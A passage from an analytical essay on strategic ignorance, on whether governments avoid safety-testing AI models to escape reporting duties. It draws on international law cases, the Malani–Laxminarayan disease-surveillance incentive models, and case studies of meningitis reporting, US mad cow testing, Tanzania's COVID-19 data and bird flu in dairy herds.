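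In *Criminally Ignorant*, Alexander Sarch argues that someone who acts in willful ignorance can be as culpable as someone who acts knowingly, but only if their failure to find out was a serious enough breach of their duty to inform themselves. On this view, we can judge people without guessing what they would have done had they known the truth.

The two accounts can lead to different judgements of State A if its ministers would delay the release after a bad result, but avoid the test because they fear penalties from other governments. Their willingness to delay counts in their favour on Luban's account, but on Sarch's they may still be about as culpable as ministers who knew, because the test was cheap, the institute was ready to run it, and hospital patients could die if the danger went undetected. Sarch's approach seems better suited to governments, because outsiders can find out what a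 test would have cost far more easily than what a cabinet would have done with the result.

### When one part of a government knows and another doesn't

A real government consists of many bodies that often keep information from one another, so the assumption so far that State A either knows or doesn't know is a simplification. Its intelligence agency might have tested the model without the knowledge of the foreign ministry, which reports to the treaty body.

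International law generally treats the conduct of any state organ as the conduct of the state. In another part of the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice considered Serbia's duty to arrest Mladić, whom the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia had indicted for genocide. According to press reports in 2006, Serbia's foreign minister said that the intelligence services knew where Mladić was living but had not told the authorities who could order his arrest, allegedly because some intelligence officers were still loyal to him. Serbia didn't dispute the reports, and the court found that it had breached its duty.

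Serbia was therefore responsible even if the officials who could have ordered Mladić's arrest didn't know where he was. It had to do what it reasonably could to find him, and it would have failed in that duty whether its intelligence services were hiding his address or had never looked for it. But the court didn't set a general rule that a state knows whatever any of its agencies knows.

Officials can deliberately divide knowledge within a government. The intelligence agency can classify its tests, brief a few ministers orally and leave the full report with a contractor. The foreign ministry can ask only the civilian testing institute for results each year. The institute truthfully replies that it has none, and a diplomat unknowingly signs a false declaration. Using a contractor probably wouldn't help State A in court, because the International Court of Justice attributes to a state what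 others do on its instructions. But the treaty body would first have to learn that the report existed.

State A as a whole is then concealing a result, while its foreign ministry is strategically ignorant of it. But governments also have security reasons to keep these tests secret, so such secrecy is weak evidence that a government is trying to evade a duty to report.

A test is worth less to a state when only some of its people learn the result, as the invented figures for State A illustrate. Early warning was worth 60 to State A if the model was dangerous, but only if the warning reached the people who run its hospitals and power grid. Suppose secrecy halves this to 30. With a 0.2 chance of danger, the expected value of the warning is then 6. Subtracting 1 for running the test and the usual 5 for reporting nothing leaves 0, minus the expected loss from a leak, which is 19 times the chance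 that a bad result leaks.

State A gets −5 if it doesn't test and −9 if it tests and reports honestly. Testing in secret is better for State A than either option as long as the chance of a leak is below 5/19, or about 26 percent. Instead of ending testing, a duty to report may therefore push it into the most secretive part of a government. State A would still learn of the danger, but fewer of its hospitals would, and other countries would hear nothing.

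Suppose criminals later use the model to attack hospitals abroad, and a court has jurisdiction. The table shows whether State A could probably defend itself by pleading ignorance if the court extended the three standards to AI.

| What happened in State A | Actual knowledge required | "Should have known" is enough | Duty to assess the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intelligence agency found the danger but didn't tell the foreign ministry | Probably not, if the test comes to light | No | No, but State A did carry out an assessment |
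| Nobody tested, but the company's engineers had warned a minister | Perhaps, since a warning isn't proof | No | No |
| Nobody tested, but foreign institutes had found similar models dangerous | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Nobody tested, and there was no sign of danger | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, depending on whether State A had to check for a risk first |

Most of these answers depend on what State A had already heard. To stay safe under the "should have known" standard, a government would have to avoid warnings as well as tests, which is hard when developers, researchers and allies publish their findings.

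### Governments that avoid a conclusion

A government can also collect the facts but refuse to say what they amount to. In the spring of 1994, extremists in Rwanda killed hundreds of thousands of people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A US Defense Department discussion paper dated 1 May urged caution about the word "genocide", because a finding of genocide could commit the government "to actually 'do something'". Later that month, a State Department memo advised the secretary of state that he could say that "acts of genocide" had occurred. The memo said that this statement would have no particular legal consequences but could increase pressure on the United States to act. In June, the department's spokeswoman was still using that phrase and avoiding saying plainly that a genocide was happening in Rwanda.

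American officials made a similar choice in July 2013, after Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. US law restricted aid to the government of any country where a military coup had deposed the elected leader, and Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. The State Department announced that the law didn't require it to decide formally whether a coup had taken place, and that doing so was not in the national interest. Aid could therefore continue, although the administration held back some weapons that October.

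American officials had plenty of information about the killings in Rwanda, and the Egyptian army took power in public. Officials refused to draw a conclusion from what they already knew, so neither case is an example of strategic ignorance. The two cases do show that officials notice when a formal finding would create obligations, and that they will go to some trouble to avoid making one. In Rwanda, the political pressure that would follow a finding seems to have worried them at least as much as the law.

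State A could also run a test and avoid stating what the result means. Its institute could record that the model took over a simulated network in six of ten attempts, without anyone in the government ever saying that the model was dangerous. This is less harmful than not testing, because State A could still act on the score. It also wouldn't protect State A under a rule like the one in the Bosnian case, where the duty to act depends on awareness of a serious risk, whatever a government calls it. A reporting duty triggered by the score would be harder to avoid in this way, but it might lead a government not to test at all.

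### How a state differs from a firm

A state can resist a demand for documents more easily than a firm can, especially in an international court. When the International Court of Justice asked Britain for the naval orders behind its passage through the Corfu Channel, Britain pleaded naval secrecy, and the court drew no adverse conclusion. In the Bosnian case, Serbia blacked out parts of its defence council's records. The court declined Bosnia's requests to call for full copies, pointing out that Bosnia had extensive evidence from elsewhere. The court can call for documents under its statute, but it can only take "formal note" if a state refuses.

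Many disputes would never reach the court, which can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, for example through a treaty or a special agreement like the one between Britain and Albania. State A could refuse to accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about AI. A government therefore has less reason than a firm to avoid a test for fear of a lawsuit abroad, and more reason to worry about leaks, its own legislature and its allies.

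Firms and states also face penalties from different parties. A court that orders a firm to pay damages is supposed to be neutral and to base the amount on the harm done. If State A reports a dangerous model, the governments that decide how to respond may be its commercial and military rivals. They can ban the model to protect their own AI companies, or use the report to demand concessions on other issues. They can do either before the model has harmed anyone, and State A has no judge to ask for a smaller penalty.

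Part of the harm from an undetected danger falls on the state's own population. A chemical company that escapes liability can leave its victims to cope with their illness. If criminals use an AI model against State A's hospitals, its own citizens suffer, its public services have to recover, and voters may blame the government. This gives State A a reason to test, which many firms lack. The reason is weaker if ministers expect to leave office before an attack, and weaker still if the hospitals most at risk are in other countries.

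## How do penalties and aid change a state's decision to look?

A government that searches for disease among its people runs much the same risk as one that tests an AI model. If it reports an outbreak, foreign doctors may come to help, but its trading partners may close their borders. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, modeled how these responses affect both what a country reports and how hard it looks. Their model is the closest formal account of a state choosing to stay ignorant.

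Of the model's several versions, the 2007 draft covers the decision to look most fully, but it is unfinished, and a footnote to its proofs still reads "Double check transcription of proof." *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), the published version, treats reporting as a signaling game, where only the country sees the signs of an outbreak and those signs may be wrong. Its abstract covers reporting but not how hard countries look, so the results on looking here come from the drafts.

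### Who moves when, and what each can see

The players are a country that may suffer an outbreak, its trading partners, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. An outbreak is a small local infection that could grow into a national epidemic. The game runs as follows:

1. The country decides how much to spend on surveillance, meaning the search for disease in its population. The WHO may add a subsidy.
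2. An outbreak occurs with a small probability, p0. The more the country has spent, the likelier it is to detect one, although each extra sum helps less than the last.
3. If the country gets a positive test result, it decides whether to report it.
4. If it reports, the WHO sends medical aid, c, and the trading partners impose a penalty, S, by cutting trade and travel. They act at the same time and can't coordinate.
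5. The outbreak may become an epidemic, which would kill y of the country's people and others abroad. Aid makes an epidemic less likely, and the trade restrictions limit its spread to other countries.

Only the country knows its risk of an outbreak, what it spent on surveillance and what its tests showed. The WHO and the trading partners know only how the risk varies across countries. The country can prove a positive result but not a negative one, because it could easily fake a negative by testing people it knows to be healthy.

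### When does a country report, and when does it look?

Let p1(0) be the chance that an outbreak becomes an epidemic without aid, and p1(c) the chance with aid. The country reports a positive result if

S ≤ [p1(0) − p1(c)] × y

The right side is the number of deaths aid is expected to prevent, measured in the same units as the penalty. Suppose an epidemic would do the country 100 units of harm, and aid cuts the chance of one from 60 percent to 20 percent. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Aid is then worth 40 units, and the country reports if the penalty is no more than 40.

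Aid also works indirectly by making an epidemic less likely, so the trading partners have less to fear and impose a smaller penalty. But neither they nor the WHO can bargain in advance by promising a particular response, because the country foresees that each will do what suits it once a report arrives. This may be less of a problem for governments that deal with one another for years. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) found that a country is more willing to report truthfully if the game repeats forever than if it is played once.

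The country has to choose its surveillance before it knows whether there is an outbreak. It keeps spending until the last unit of money just pays for itself:

p0 × q′ × {[p1(0) − p1(c)] × y − S} = 1

Here q′ is the increase in the chance of detection from the last unit of surveillance. The expression in braces is the value to the country of finding an outbreak, minus the penalty. If that value is zero or less, no amount of surveillance is worthwhile for the country.

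A country that won't report an outbreak therefore has no reason to look for one. Malani and Laxminarayan assume that the country has no medical resources of its own, so it can't treat an outbreak without outside help. A hidden result would bring no aid and prevent no deaths, and the country would be paying for information it couldn't use.

For example, suppose the chance of an outbreak is 20 percent, and the country can build laboratories for 0.8 each. Each laboratory halves the chance of missing an outbreak. The first pays for itself if finding an outbreak is worth at least 8 to the country, the second if it is worth at least 16, and the third if it is worth at least 32. The table also includes a penalty without a report, which the next part explains.

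| Penalty after a report | Penalty without a report | Value of finding and reporting an outbreak | Would it report? | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | Yes | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | Yes | 2 |
| 35 | 0 | 5 | Yes | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | −10 | No | 0 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | Yes | 2 |

At a penalty of 35, the country would report any outbreak it found, but it doesn't look for one. As penalties rise, it stops looking for outbreaks before it would start hiding them, so an absence of cover-ups doesn't show that the penalties are harmless.

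Paying for a country's search has a limited effect. In Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), an earlier draft by the same two economists with the same title, each dollar that the WHO gives for surveillance replaces a dollar of the country's own money, unless the WHO gives more than the country would have spent. The subsidy also doesn't make the country more willing to report what it finds, because the country decides whether to report after the search is over.

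### Why a penalty for silence can help

Trading partners may restrict trade with a country that reports nothing, because it may have missed an outbreak or hidden one. If we again call this penalty U, only the difference between S, the penalty after a report, and U discourages reporting. The country reports if S − U is no greater than the value of aid, and finding an outbreak is worth U more than when silence carried no penalty. In the table, a penalty of 50 after a report stops both reporting and looking, but adding a penalty of 30 for silence restores both.

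Malani and Laxminarayan prove that the penalty for silence increases a country's own spending on surveillance if all countries already report and the WHO's subsidy doesn't make that spending more productive. But the WHO would subsidize surveillance less, because the trade restrictions would already limit the spread of undetected outbreaks.

They list real cases of what they call preemptive sanctions. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries, which they classify as a response to bird flu before any outbreak among those countries' animals. American beef exports fell by 80 percent in 2003 without any human infections. The beef case fits the theory less well, because buyers were reacting to the discovery of an infected American cow, which is a kind of report.

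Laxminarayan and Malani's 2006 draft also considers a penalty on countries that suffer an epidemic without having reported the outbreak that led to it. Like strict liability, it applies whatever the country knew, so a country can't avoid it by not looking. If this penalty were 50, and 60 percent of untreated outbreaks became epidemics, finding an outbreak would be worth another 30. But other governments would have to punish a country in the middle of a disaster, which may be politically impossible, and they could take little more from a country that has already lost its trade.

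### Why better tests can mean less looking

The discussion so far has assumed that a positive result is always right. Malani and Laxminarayan also allow for false positives and ask what happens when tests improve. Trading partners trust a report more, so they impose a heavier penalty after one. They also trust silence more, because a country that looks is less likely to have missed an outbreak, so they impose a lighter penalty when there is no report. Both changes make reporting less attractive compared with staying silent.

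If half of all positive results are wrong, aid after a positive result is worth 20 on average, not 40. If the penalty is 20 after a report and 10 without one, reporting leaves the country 10 better off than staying silent. Now suppose a new test is never wrong, so aid is worth 40, but the penalty rises to 50 after a report and falls to 5 without one. Reporting would leave the country 5 worse off than staying silent, so it hides its results and has no reason to look. If the penalty after a report had risen only to 40, the country would still have been 5 better off reporting.

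The outcome therefore depends on whether penalties grow faster than the benefits of accuracy. With greater accuracy, the WHO sends more aid because it expects fewer false alarms, and the country suffers fewer penalties for outbreaks that never happened. The introduction to the 2007 draft says that better technology reduces countries' investment in surveillance, but the formal result is weaker. Countries spend more on avoiding false positives, while their spending on finding real outbreaks could rise or fall. That spending is certain to fall only under extra assumptions about how quickly aid and trade restrictions lose their effect.

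In the 2007 version, the effect on reporting is also ambiguous. In the 2006 draft, better tests made countries more willing to report, because trading partners couldn't observe the tests' accuracy and so didn't adjust their penalties to it. The claim in the 2011 abstract is only that better detection "may not promote" disclosure. Together, these versions show that a better test can backfire, but they don't show that it usually does.

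### How an audit can restart unraveling

Unraveling fails among these countries because a safe country can't prove that it is safe. An outside auditor could supply the proof, but the country could then no longer hide a positive result.

In their 2006 draft, Laxminarayan and Malani work through a simple case with no aid and surveillance that never misses an outbreak. Suppose five countries have outbreak risks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and the penalty for a confirmed outbreak is 100. The trading partners can't tell the countries apart, so each unaudited country expects to lose 30, the average. The country at 10 percent would expect to lose only 10 if audited, so it accepts an audit, and so does the country at 20 percent. The country at 30 percent loses nothing by joining them. The remaining two have an average risk of 45 percent, so the country at 40 percent now accepts as well. Only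 the riskiest country remains unaudited, so its trading partners can identify it.

This case leaves out the choice of how hard to look, which the appendix to the 2007 draft includes. In the appendix, a country that would rather not report, and accepts an audit only to escape suspicion, spends nothing on surveillance because anything it found would become public. The auditors have established its risk, but it has stopped looking for outbreaks. The 2006 draft describes a similar effect and adds that trading partners will keep penalizing audited countries somewhat, in case they have missed something. That makes an audit less attractive and can slow the unraveling. To prevent strategic ignorance, auditors would have to check how hard a state looks as well as what it has found.

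### What changes if a state can act alone?

The assumption that a country can't use a finding without outside help fits AI poorly. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders fix their systems (Ding 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). A government with authority over a developer could order similar steps without telling any other government why.

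Malani and Laxminarayan saw that the assumption was odd, noting that a country that could control outbreaks on its own would look for them even if it never reported any. The 2006 draft allows for this ability, which makes it the better guide to AI.

If the state in the invented example could cut the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 30 percent by itself, and to 20 percent with outside help, acting alone would be worth 30 and outside help only another 10. The state would then report voluntarily only if the penalty were 10 or less, compared with 40 or less before. But a finding that it kept secret would still be worth 30, enough to pay for two laboratories.

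| Penalty after a report | State that can't act alone | State that can act alone and may hide results | State that can act alone and obeys a duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 laboratories, reports | 3 laboratories, reports | 3 laboratories, reports |
| 20 | 2 laboratories, reports | 2 laboratories, hides results | 2 laboratories, reports |
| 30 | 1 laboratory, reports | 2 laboratories, hides results | 1 laboratory, reports |
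| 50 | No laboratories | 2 laboratories, hides results | No laboratories |

A state that can act alone on what it finds is more willing to run safety tests but less willing to report the results. If it may hide the results, even a very large penalty doesn't stop it from testing. If it obeys a duty to report, it responds to penalties just as a state that can't act alone does, because it can no longer use a finding without incurring the penalty.

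A penalty for not reporting encourages states to report. But if a state intends to hide what it finds, the penalty doesn't affect how hard it looks, because it incurs the penalty either way. The penalty increases looking only if the state has to report, or if the penalty is high enough to make reporting worthwhile. Audits reward safe states, but they discourage looking among states that would otherwise have looked in secret.

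Some governments are close to the original assumption. State D has no power over the foreign company that built the model, so it could do little with a bad result except warn its hospitals. If a developer has published a model's files for anyone to download, even the developer's home government can't withdraw them. These governments need outside help to get much value from a test.

The earlier calculation for State A assumed that other governments would drop their precautions once it reported a good result. In the disease model, nobody believes a negative result, so the penalty for silence continues. If that happened to State A, it would get −13 instead of −9 from testing under a duty to report, and still −5 from not testing. It would then run the test only if the penalty for silence exceeded 45, rather than 9. Such penalties may therefore do little to encourage AI testing unless a state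 can also convince others of a good result.

### What would play the part of medical aid?

Medical aid rewards reporting because it makes the reported danger less harmful. For a cyber capability, the closest equivalent is help from people who control things State A doesn't. A foreign software company could repair a flaw that the model had exploited, or a foreign developer could strengthen its model's safeguards. Another country's institute could repeat the test and identify the networks most at risk.

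In the original calculation, in which State A obeys a duty to report and a good result clears it, this help would have to be worth more than 20 to make State A test. If other governments kept up their precautions after a good result, it would have to be worth more than 40. Some evidence from disease reporting suggests that help matters. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) linked reduced reporting of meningitis to a vaccination rule for pilgrims to Mecca. It linked the later provision of vaccines to more reporting by countries that had not reported before.

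Ding models a version of this trade-off for AI companies. A laboratory with proof of a dangerous capability can publish a warning. Defenders then protect their systems, which also benefits the laboratory because it would suffer in an industry-wide accident. But a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The defensive work serves as aid and the rival's acceleration as a penalty, although nobody intends it as one. Rival governments might react to each other's warnings in the same way.

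Laboratories with the most valuable lead have the most to lose by publishing a warning, so they stay silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18 percent of the advanced laboratories with proof of a danger publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. When laboratories can also report confidentially to defenders, 31 percent of the advanced laboratories and 33 percent of the others report the danger, publicly or privately, and the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings.

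Rewards that don't reduce the danger are riskier than those that do. In Ding's model, paying laboratories to publish leads to more warnings but also to more acceleration, and beyond a certain point it makes an accident more likely. Ding assumes that the laboratory already has its evidence, so these results concern disclosure. They apply to testing only in that a laboratory that expects to gain from a warning has more reason to look for something to warn about.

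### What would more accurate AI tests do?

If State A is allowed to keep its results secret, a better test simply gives it better information. A test that catches every dangerous model has an expected benefit of 12 before costs, compared with 6 for a test that misses half of them.

A duty to report can make a state prefer a less accurate test. Suppose again that other governments keep up their precautions after a good result. The perfect test leaves State A 8 worse off than not testing. The test that misses half of the dangerous models leaves State A only 4.5 worse off, because that test is less likely to produce a result that must be reported. If a rule forced State A to run one of the two, it would choose the weaker test, and it might well prefer State C's quiz to both.

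Accuracy can also help by making good results more convincing. If a good result from the perfect test persuaded other governments to drop their precautions, that test would leave State A only 4 worse off, slightly less than the weak test would. Outsiders would need a way to check the result, perhaps by repeating the test on the same model.

How realistic a test is also affects the penalty. A model's success on a range without active defenders, like AISI's, could be a false positive for other governments deciding on a penalty, because the model might fail against a defended target. A range with live defenders would spare State A some penalties over abilities that don't work in practice, but success there would be more alarming and could bring a heavier penalty. If the disease model is any guide, the penalty could grow enough to cancel the benefit.

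### What if outsiders can look too?

Trading partners also hear rumours from sources such as local newspapers and online chat rooms, but many are wrong. The 2006 draft cites a WHO team that checked 40 rumours of bird flu in early 2004 and found 31 false. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, better rumours still have an advantage over better official tests. When a rumour suggests an outbreak and the country says nothing, its partners increase the penalty for silence, whereas a better official test makes them reduce it.

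Independent researchers and foreign institutes could have a similar effect on AI testing. If they found a dangerous ability in State A's model, State A would come under suspicion whether it had tested or not, so it would gain less by staying ignorant. But they need access to the model, which is easier to get after the model is released than before, when State A's own test would be most useful.

*Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) models a health agency that can see an outbreak for itself and may publish what it knows. Other countries then choose how much help to send and how strict a ban to impose. Countries with closer ties to the affected country send more help and impose a milder ban, because disruption there also hurts them. In the model, they impose no ban once the strength of those ties, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches the probability that the outbreak is severe.

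Closely tied countries therefore report regardless of what the agency does. Isolated ones report only if they expect the agency to publish anyway, since they would then suffer the ban even if they stayed silent. By analogy, a country whose AI models run in many foreign banks and hospitals might have less to fear from a bad test result than one with few customers abroad. However, the country in Ge's model always knows about its own outbreak, so the model doesn't show whether an isolated government would look for one.

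### Where disease and AI differ

Trade restrictions discourage honesty, but they also protect people. Malani and Laxminarayan find that if trading partners gave more weight to what their restrictions cost the affected country, they would impose lighter ones and the WHO would send more aid, but more people would die after a positive result. A travel ban can slow a virus, but a ban on State A's model wouldn't stop criminals elsewhere from using it to attack a hospital in the country that imposed the ban. Other governments would therefore give up less protection by reducing the penalty if the danger was this kind of misuse, and more if the danger was that the model might malfunction in their own hospitals.

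Another difference is that an epidemic eventually becomes obvious, so a country that doesn't look for one can only delay the bad news. Investigators may never trace an AI-assisted attack to a model, so State A could stay ignorant, which makes not looking more attractive.

Malani and Laxminarayan also treat the chance of an outbreak as fixed, whereas State A can affect how dangerous its models are by regulating developers. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009), a summary of the two economists' research in *Resources*, describes a separate model that includes prevention. In that model, countries look harder for diseases they can control, with their own resources or outside help, but do less to prevent them. Similarly, a government that expected to fix any danger found in a test might let developers take more risks beforehand.

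In the same model, penalties proportional to an outbreak's size when the country reports it could encourage surveillance, because they reward early reporting. The equivalent for AI would be a smaller penalty for a danger that State A reported before an AI model's release than for one it reported after thousands of companies had begun using the model. Countries also have less reason to look for diseases that spread very fast, because detection brings little benefit. State A may likewise gain little from testing an AI model whose files are circulating freely.

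## Have states stopped looking when findings brought penalties?

The disease model predicts that a country will search less for outbreaks when reporting one does the country more harm than good. This prediction is hard to check, because outsiders usually see only what a country reports. If it reports no cases, there may have been no disease, nobody may have looked, or officials may have found cases and kept quiet.

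### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

The best statistical evidence that incentives matter is the 2014 study by Laxminarayan and colleagues, who examined African countries' reports of bacterial meningitis to the WHO. In 1987, the disease broke out at the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. From 1988, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a $55 vaccine, which many couldn't afford. Saudi officials didn't enforce the rule strictly, but reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens.

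The incentive changed after a large epidemic in 1996, when the WHO set up a group to supply subsidized vaccines. To get them, a country had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold.

The researchers recorded whether each country reported any cases each year, then tracked the share that did. Before the Saudi rule, that share barely changed from year to year. From 1989 to 1995, the yearly change was 5.0 percentage points lower than before the rule, so two or three more of the 54 countries stopped reporting each year. From 1997 to 2002, when vaccines were available, the yearly change was 6.2 points higher than before the rule.

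Countries might have become worse at reporting every disease, so the researchers used measles, which the Saudi rule didn't affect, as a control. Measles reporting also declined slightly after 1988. After adjusting for this, the fall in meningitis reporting shrinks to 3.4 points and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The later rise grows to 6.6 points and remains clearly significant, so the evidence that the reward worked is stronger than the evidence that the penalty did.

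Reporting fell much more outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks. Between 1966 and 1979, belt countries had reported about four and a half times as many cases on average as the others. The researchers suggest that Saudi Arabia would not have believed a belt country that suddenly reported no cases. A country that had only ever reported a few cases could stop reporting them without arousing suspicion.

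The Saudi rule might also have led more people to get vaccinated, leaving fewer cases to report. The researchers reply that reporting should then have fallen in the worst-affected countries too. Their reply doesn't rule out this explanation, because they counted only whether a country reported any cases. Vaccination could have eliminated a handful of cases in one country but only reduced thousands in another, which would still have had cases to report. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of study can't prove causation.

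These data are limited as evidence of strategic ignorance mainly because they show what countries reported, not whether they looked for cases. A health ministry that told its clinics to stop looking would produce the same figures as one that counted its cases and withheld the counts. The vaccine scheme gives some indication about looking, since a country needed weekly counts to qualify, and the researchers say the scheme sped up improvements in surveillance. But the WHO also introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis at that time, which may explain part of the change.

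### Mad cow disease and the American beef trade

Outsiders can see how much the US government tests for mad cow disease, because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes the number of cattle it tests. The disease, formally bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), destroys the brains of cattle and can cause a fatal illness in people who eat infected beef. Laboratories can detect it only in dead animals.

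Before 2004, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) aimed to test 12,500 cattle a year for BSE, but it often missed those most likely to be infected. In *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Surveillance Program* (2004), the USDA Office of Inspector General reviewed the cases of 680 cattle that slaughterhouse inspectors had condemned for symptoms of nervous disease, and could confirm tests on only 162. The inspector general blamed confusion over the rules and poor coordination between two agencies, though a government afraid of finding the disease might also run such a programme.

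In December 2003, the US Department of Agriculture found its first case of mad cow disease, in Washington State. More than 50 countries stopped importing American beef, according to CBS News' *Mad Cow Strategy Needs Beefing Up*. They included Japan, South Korea and Mexico, three of the four largest buyers. The department then tested far more cattle than before, taking 787,711 samples between June 2004 and August 2006, according to its own figures.

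The United States looked harder after a finding had brought one of the heaviest penalties in the food trade. This is consistent with the theory, because importers were already punishing American beef and silence no longer protected it. The Congressional Research Service (2004) noted that Japan had at first insisted on tests for every animal. In the terms used for State A, the penalty without a report had risen close to the penalty after one. A simpler explanation is that a government that finds a dangerous disease wants to know how common it is.

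In July 2006, the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would cut BSE testing to about 40,000 animals a year. Agriculture Secretary Mike Johanns said about 759,000 tests had found only two more cases and proved that the country had no significant problem. The cut would reduce the yearly cost from about $52 million to $8 million (CIDRAP News, *USDA to cut back BSE testing program*, 2006). Japan was about to resume imports, so the department was also losing a reason to test. But the official reason is enough to explain the cut. Johanns had told trading partners in advance, and the new level was still more than three times the pre-2004 goal.

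### Two kinds of test that the department turned down

One of those two cases nearly went undetected. In November 2004, rapid tests on a cow's brain gave three strongly positive results at a contract laboratory and three more at the department's own laboratory. A slower confirmatory test was negative. The department's scientists planned further tests, but headquarters rejected the plan.

According to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Surveillance Program* (2006), officials defended the refusal by saying that the confirmatory test was an internationally recognized "gold standard" and that further tests would undermine confidence in the department's procedures. The inspector general, Phyllis Fong, ordered another test anyway in June 2005. It was positive, and a reference laboratory in England confirmed the infection. The department announced the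 result and began requiring two kinds of confirmatory test.

The refusal comes close to meeting the three conditions for strategic ignorance. The tests existed, the department or its British partners could run them, and a few more tests on one brain would have cost little compared with a programme of hundreds of thousands of tests. Japan had agreed the month before to let some American beef back in, so a second case would have come at a bad time.

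The third condition is less certain. Officials said they feared the effect of running more tests, which is not quite the same as fearing a positive result. They may also have trusted the test they had. The inspector general blamed rigid procedures and weak quality control, not trade. According to the department, the English laboratory agreed that the November sample could not have confirmed the disease (CIDRAP News, *Second US BSE case prompts change in testing policy*, 2005). One of that laboratory's experts thought the retest had probably made the American programme more credible, the opposite of what headquarters had expected.

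The department also stopped a private company from testing. Creekstone Farms, a Kansas meatpacker, said the loss of export markets was costing it $200,000 a day. In February 2004, it asked to buy enough rapid tests for all the roughly 300,000 cattle it slaughtered each year. The department refused, and in *Creekstone Farms v. AGRI* (2008) the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld its power to restrict the tests.

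The department argued that the tests would reveal almost nothing about young, healthy animals. BSE takes about five years on average to produce symptoms, and the rapid test works only in the last two or three months before they appear. Most American cattle go to slaughter before age two. A clean result would therefore give buyers false assurance. Chief Judge Sentelle, who dissented, thought Creekstone only wanted to show foreign buyers that its beef was as well tested as their own.

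Larger meatpackers opposed Creekstone because they feared unraveling. If Creekstone advertised that it had tested every animal, they worried they would have to pay for the same tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court sides with USDA on mad cow*.

Within months of the refusal, the department was testing cattle that couldn't walk or had died on farms, which were far more likely to have the disease than Creekstone's young animals. Fear of more positive results could also explain the refusal, but it fits badly with this testing, because a department that wanted to avoid findings would have cut those tests first.

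### Tanzania's missing COVID-19 figures

Tanzania confirmed its first case of COVID-19 in March 2020 and soon stopped publishing national figures. The last count was 509 cases and 21 deaths, which sources date to either late April or 8 May. President John Magufuli complained that the figures were causing panic and dismissed the testing kits as faulty, saying samples from a goat and a papaya had come back positive. The government fired the director of the national laboratory and dissolved its COVID-19 information team, according to Global Voices' *In Tanzania, full-throttle COVID-19 denial leaves citizens without access to public health* (2021).

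Magufuli had good reason to dislike high COVID-19 figures, because he was reopening the country, inviting tourists back and facing an election in October. But an official told the Taipei Times (2020) that Tanzania had missed out on "tens of millions of dollars" in aid because it wouldn't engage with donors.

Tanzania seems to have tested little from the start. *People Will Continue to Suffer If the Virus Is Around*, a study of African children during the pandemic, reports 652 tests there by late May 2020, compared with 59,620 in Kenya and 82,271 in Uganda. The Tanzanian figure may be incomplete, since it would mean that more than three-quarters of tests were positive. *Influence of COVID-19 on female sex workers in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania* reports that the government cut back testing and monitoring after Magufuli declared the virus eradicated in June.

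In May, the WHO believed it had an agreement to join surveillance missions around Tanzania. The government cancelled all of them on the day they were due to start, without giving a reason. Refusing help with a search is stronger evidence that a state doesn't want to look than a low number of tests, which a shortage of kits could explain. Burkina Faso mostly tested arriving travellers and the contacts of known cases because it had too few kits. But WHO staff would have seen whatever the missions found, so Tanzania may have wanted to hide results from outsiders while still collecting them itself.

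In June 2021, after Magufuli's death, Tanzania's deputy health minister said that "statistics have always been there", according to *Tanzania kept Covid-19 data all along, says deputy minister* (The EastAfrican, 2021). If so, Tanzania had largely concealed its data rather than stopped collecting it. But the minister had a reason to say this, because Tanzania was seeking a $571 million loan from the International Monetary Fund, which required it to release data.

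Magufuli may also have believed what he said about the kits, and a leader who thinks a test is worthless isn't avoiding information by refusing it. But the African Union's disease control agency found no fault with Tanzania's testing, according to DW, and the record doesn't show whether his distrust was sincere or an excuse.

### Bird flu in American dairy herds

In March 2024, American officials found the H5N1 bird flu virus in dairy cattle in Texas. A farmer whose herd tested positive could face quarantine, lost income and a damaged reputation. From April, a federal order required that milking cows be tested before they crossed state lines and that any positive results be reported. Most other testing was voluntary, which let many farmers avoid finding out whether their herds were infected.

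Many farmers apparently chose not to test. That summer, the department offered a voluntary weekly test of a farm's milk tank. Alberta Farmer Express' *Bird flu sparking COVID memories on U.S. farms* reports that only six farmers had enrolled a herd by the time about 140 herds were known to be infected. In NOTUS's *Mistrust Between Farmers and the Government Is Jeopardizing Bird Flu Response*, the head of Idaho's dairy association said many farmers saw no reason to test. A Colorado farmer gave the plainest statement of the motive in any of these cases: "Sometimes it's more convenient to not know." The quotation comes from a trade website article, though, The Bullvine's *Bird Flu Undercounted in US Dairy Cattle*.

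The government had already tried to reduce the penalty. It kept the names of infected farms from the public and compensated farmers for some of their losses, according to Axios' *Health officials pitch anonymous bird flu testing* (2024). Farmers also had ordinary reasons not to test, and their reluctance fits the disease model. The head of Minnesota's milk producers said the cost of testing was hard to justify because the animal had usually left the farm before the result arrived, according to Red River Farm Network's *avian flu testing leaves some farmers uncertain* (2024).

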